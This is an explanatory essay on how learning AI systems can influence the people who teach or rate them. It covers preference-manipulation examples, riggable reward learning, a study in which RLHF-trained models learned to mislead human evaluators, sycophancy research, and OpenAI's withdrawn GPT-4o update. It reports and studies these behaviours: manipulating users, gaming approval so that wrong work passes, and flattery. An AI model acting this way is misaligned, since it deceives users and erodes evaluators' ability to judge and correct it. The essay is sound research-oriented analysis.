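Initial judgement: Σ R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)

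Current judgement: Σ R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)

Final judgement: Σ R<sub>θ<sub>H</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he believes them at the next step, and if it doesn't, he goes back to his natural state. In that state, he values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he values being shown one at 100 and being left alone at −100. The payoffs give these totals:

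| Judgement that counts | Two steps, never show | Two steps, always show | Three steps, never show | Three steps, always show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

The best policy is never to show Bob a conspiracy theory if his initial judgement counts, and to show him one every time if his final judgement counts. If his current judgement counts, the best policy depends on the number of steps, because the system needs two steps of Bob's later approval to make up for his first reaction.

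The three choices lead to different answers in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. By his initial judgement, an AI assistant should keep encouraging him to write poetry. By his current judgement, it should leave him alone. By his final judgement, it should encourage him until the last step and then stop, so that he ends up longing to be a poet again and approves of the years he spent as one.

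This choice is implicit in existing systems. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses the current judgement. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to using the final judgement, because raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced their judgement.

Using people's initial judgement can give a learner a reason to stop them from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to prefer whichever task they do. If the person starts out caring only about deliveries, a robot that serves this initial preference gains by keeping them away from the onions. A robot that serves their current preference instead gains by blocking the plates until they take up onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one delivery. Retraining on the person's latest preferences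 doesn't necessarily help either, because once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them.

### Short-sighted learners

One proposed remedy is to make the learner consider only the near future. This works for Bob if his current judgement counts, because two steps are too few for influencing him to produce a net gain in reward. But Carroll and colleagues prove a limit to this remedy in a simple class of cases, where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, every optimal policy that plans far enough ahead changes them.

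But some kinds of influence increase the learner's reward immediately. Clickbait attracts more clicks at first but later makes people trust the system less. A learner that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and encourage another.

### Influence that a teacher might welcome

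Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same payoffs as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After a nudge, she has more energy, is glad of it, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of this influence but object to what happened to Bob. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can treat them differently.

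The same difficulty arises in training. If the practitioners were right to relax their rule on proper nouns, they learned something from the model's outputs that a ban on influence would have prevented them from learning. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a recursive process in which people train language models and then learn from them, for example when the models reinforce norms about correct language. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much people change.

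Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if the result is better than having no system at all by every standard the person could come to hold. This protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, because she objects when she is tired. They compared eight objectives in total and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do so.

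The proposal also requires someone to specify what would happen without the system. This is already hard for an assistant in daily use. For a learner in training, it would mean knowing how the teacher's views would have developed if the teacher had never seen the learner's attempts.

### When influence pays

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when a learner can profit from influencing what it is taught. The learner must work out its reward function while trying to maximise it. In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. Whether the child can profit from choosing which parent to ask depends on how the parents would answer.

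| How the parents would answer | What the child's choice can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Only reveal the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | Decide the answer | Riggable |

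A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the world that the learner can discover but not alter. It is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can press a switch that changes its goal to making the other side win, without affecting which side it plays. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The program will press the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

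Riggable learning can lead to behaviour that is worse by every standard the learner might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept a certain loss of reward, as the child does here.

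In one experiment, simulated agents trained in a small grid with a parent on each side. Money to the north and a stethoscope to the south represented two careers. Each step reduced the agent's score by 0.1 points. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, both careers counted as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the money, with an expected score of 4.9 points. Under the parents' actual view, it scored −0.1.

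Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the right answer as what the teacher would have said if the learner had followed some default policy. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted no matter what the agent did. The agent then went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. This method can make any such process uninfluenceable, but it requires defining precisely who the teacher is and what counts as asking. They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Ordinary training usually allows such changes, because teachers need to be able to correct themselves.

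The remedy also discards anything the teacher learns only from the trained learner. For example, it discards a trainer's discovery that lurching is dangerous if the trainer made it by watching behaviour that the default policy would never have produced.

In RLHF, a language model's outputs cannot change a frozen reward model, but they can influence the teacher when people rate new outputs and developers train on those ratings.

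### Approval without correctness

Experiments show that training can raise people's approval of a model's work without improving the work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge outputs from language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

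The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of arguments on the same task. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

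Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
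| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After the model trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so less effort doesn't explain the errors. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each case, so a few gullible people don't explain them either. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

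The evaluators' standards need not have changed, and each person saw a question only once. The outputs changed, and the same kind of judgement became less reliable on the new ones. For example, the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. Because nobody's ratings went back into training, the study covers only one half of the loop, the learner's effect on human judgement. Another round of training on the new ratings would have rewarded the errors that people missed.

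The reward was mainly at fault, because training the models on correctness itself made them more accurate and led people to approve wrong outputs far less often. This suggests checking at least a sample of outputs with full test suites or experts who have enough time. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on their own models, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model.

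Researchers have also trained language models on ratings from simulated users, who are played by another model. In 2024 work of this kind, some models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. Simulation lets researchers run the whole training loop and set how susceptible each user is. It can show what models will learn if such users exist, but not how many real people would respond the same way.

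### Agreement in newer models

Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones, so their figures are out of date. A stronger model would get more of the questions right, but people might find its remaining mistakes harder to spot. Later research has mostly measured sycophancy, a way of winning approval by agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

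*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises this work. Sharma and colleagues' earlier analysis of preference data found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. In studies from 2025, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, changed their position when users argued with them, and supported either side of a moral conflict depending on whose account they received.

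These tests show that sycophancy persisted in later models, but not that approval ratings caused it. A finished model might agree too readily because of its original training text, its instructions or its RLHF. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that RLHF strengthens such behaviour is mostly observational. Repeating Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison on a current model would be more informative than another test of finished models.

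The same paper proposes changing the training so that agreement with a user's stated position can't increase. Among the policies that meet this condition, the method picks the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The condition covers only agreement, so a model could still gain undeserved approval by sounding confident or writing long answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

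On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. User ratings contributed to this failure. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

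Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automatic evaluations looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had added to training. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial.

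In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The clickbait example has the same structure. A rating given right after an answer can't reflect what the user will think of the advice a month later.

The episode shows that users' ratings can favour a model that its developer rejects within days. It doesn't show how much the new reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's standards, since users may always have liked agreement. Developers are more likely to catch a sudden shift like this one than a gradual one over many updates.

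OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings were good. These steps add checks that the model was not trained to pass, but they will protect less well if developers start training models on them.

### A reward model that falls behind

Developers could avoid influence on the teacher by collecting ratings once and never asking again, but then the ratings go out of date. In standard RLHF, the answers that people compare come from an early version of the language model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and estimates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as:

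1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training the language model to raise its score then makes its answers less and less like the ones people compared.

Suppose the early answers are 50 to 150 words long, and the human teachers prefer the longer ones. A simple reward model learns that longer is better. Training then pushes the answers to 600 words, and the reward model's score keeps rising even though the teachers find answers of that length tedious. In this case nobody has influenced the teachers, who would object to the long answers if asked.

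*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited ratings of the learner's early answers. This can happen when the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, because the version that best fits the early answers then generally differs from the one that best fits the current answers.

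The usual safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty keeps answers close to those people have rated, but also limits how much the policy can improve.

Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write:

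w = [π<sub>now</sub>(A) / π<sub>start</sub>(A)] × [π<sub>now</sub>(B) / π<sub>start</sub>(B)]

If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write answer A and twice as likely to write answer B, the pair counts six times as much. In the length example, comparisons between the longest answers would count most. If people's preference for length was already fading at 150 words, the new reward model would reflect this. Its scores for 600-word answers would still be extrapolations, because nobody compared answers that long. The paper's error bound reflects this weakness because it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

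A 1-billion-parameter model that summarised online posts beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% of the time after three rounds of the new method. A larger reward model stood in for people, supplying the comparisons and judging the results. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano filled that role instead, the corresponding figures were 57.0% and 70.4%.

Reweighting may not be the main reason for the improvement. Each new round also measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model, which lets the policy move further. In a separate single run, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point without reweighting raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Keeping the weights stable also required flattening them heavily, by raising them to the power 0.001. This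 turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007, although raw weights for whole texts can be far larger.

The method also assumes that the teacher's preferences don't change during training. The chance that a person prefers A to B therefore cancels out of the weights, leaving only the language model's probabilities. As a result, retraining on old comparisons can correct for changes in the learner, but not for changes in the teacher's preferences.

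New comparisons would record what people think now, including anything they have learned since the old ones were collected. But they may also reflect the model's influence, which the old comparisons do not. Developers could ask regular users and people who have never used the model to compare the same answers. If the regular users were more lenient, experts without a time limit could check whether those users had learned something or stopped noticing mistakes.
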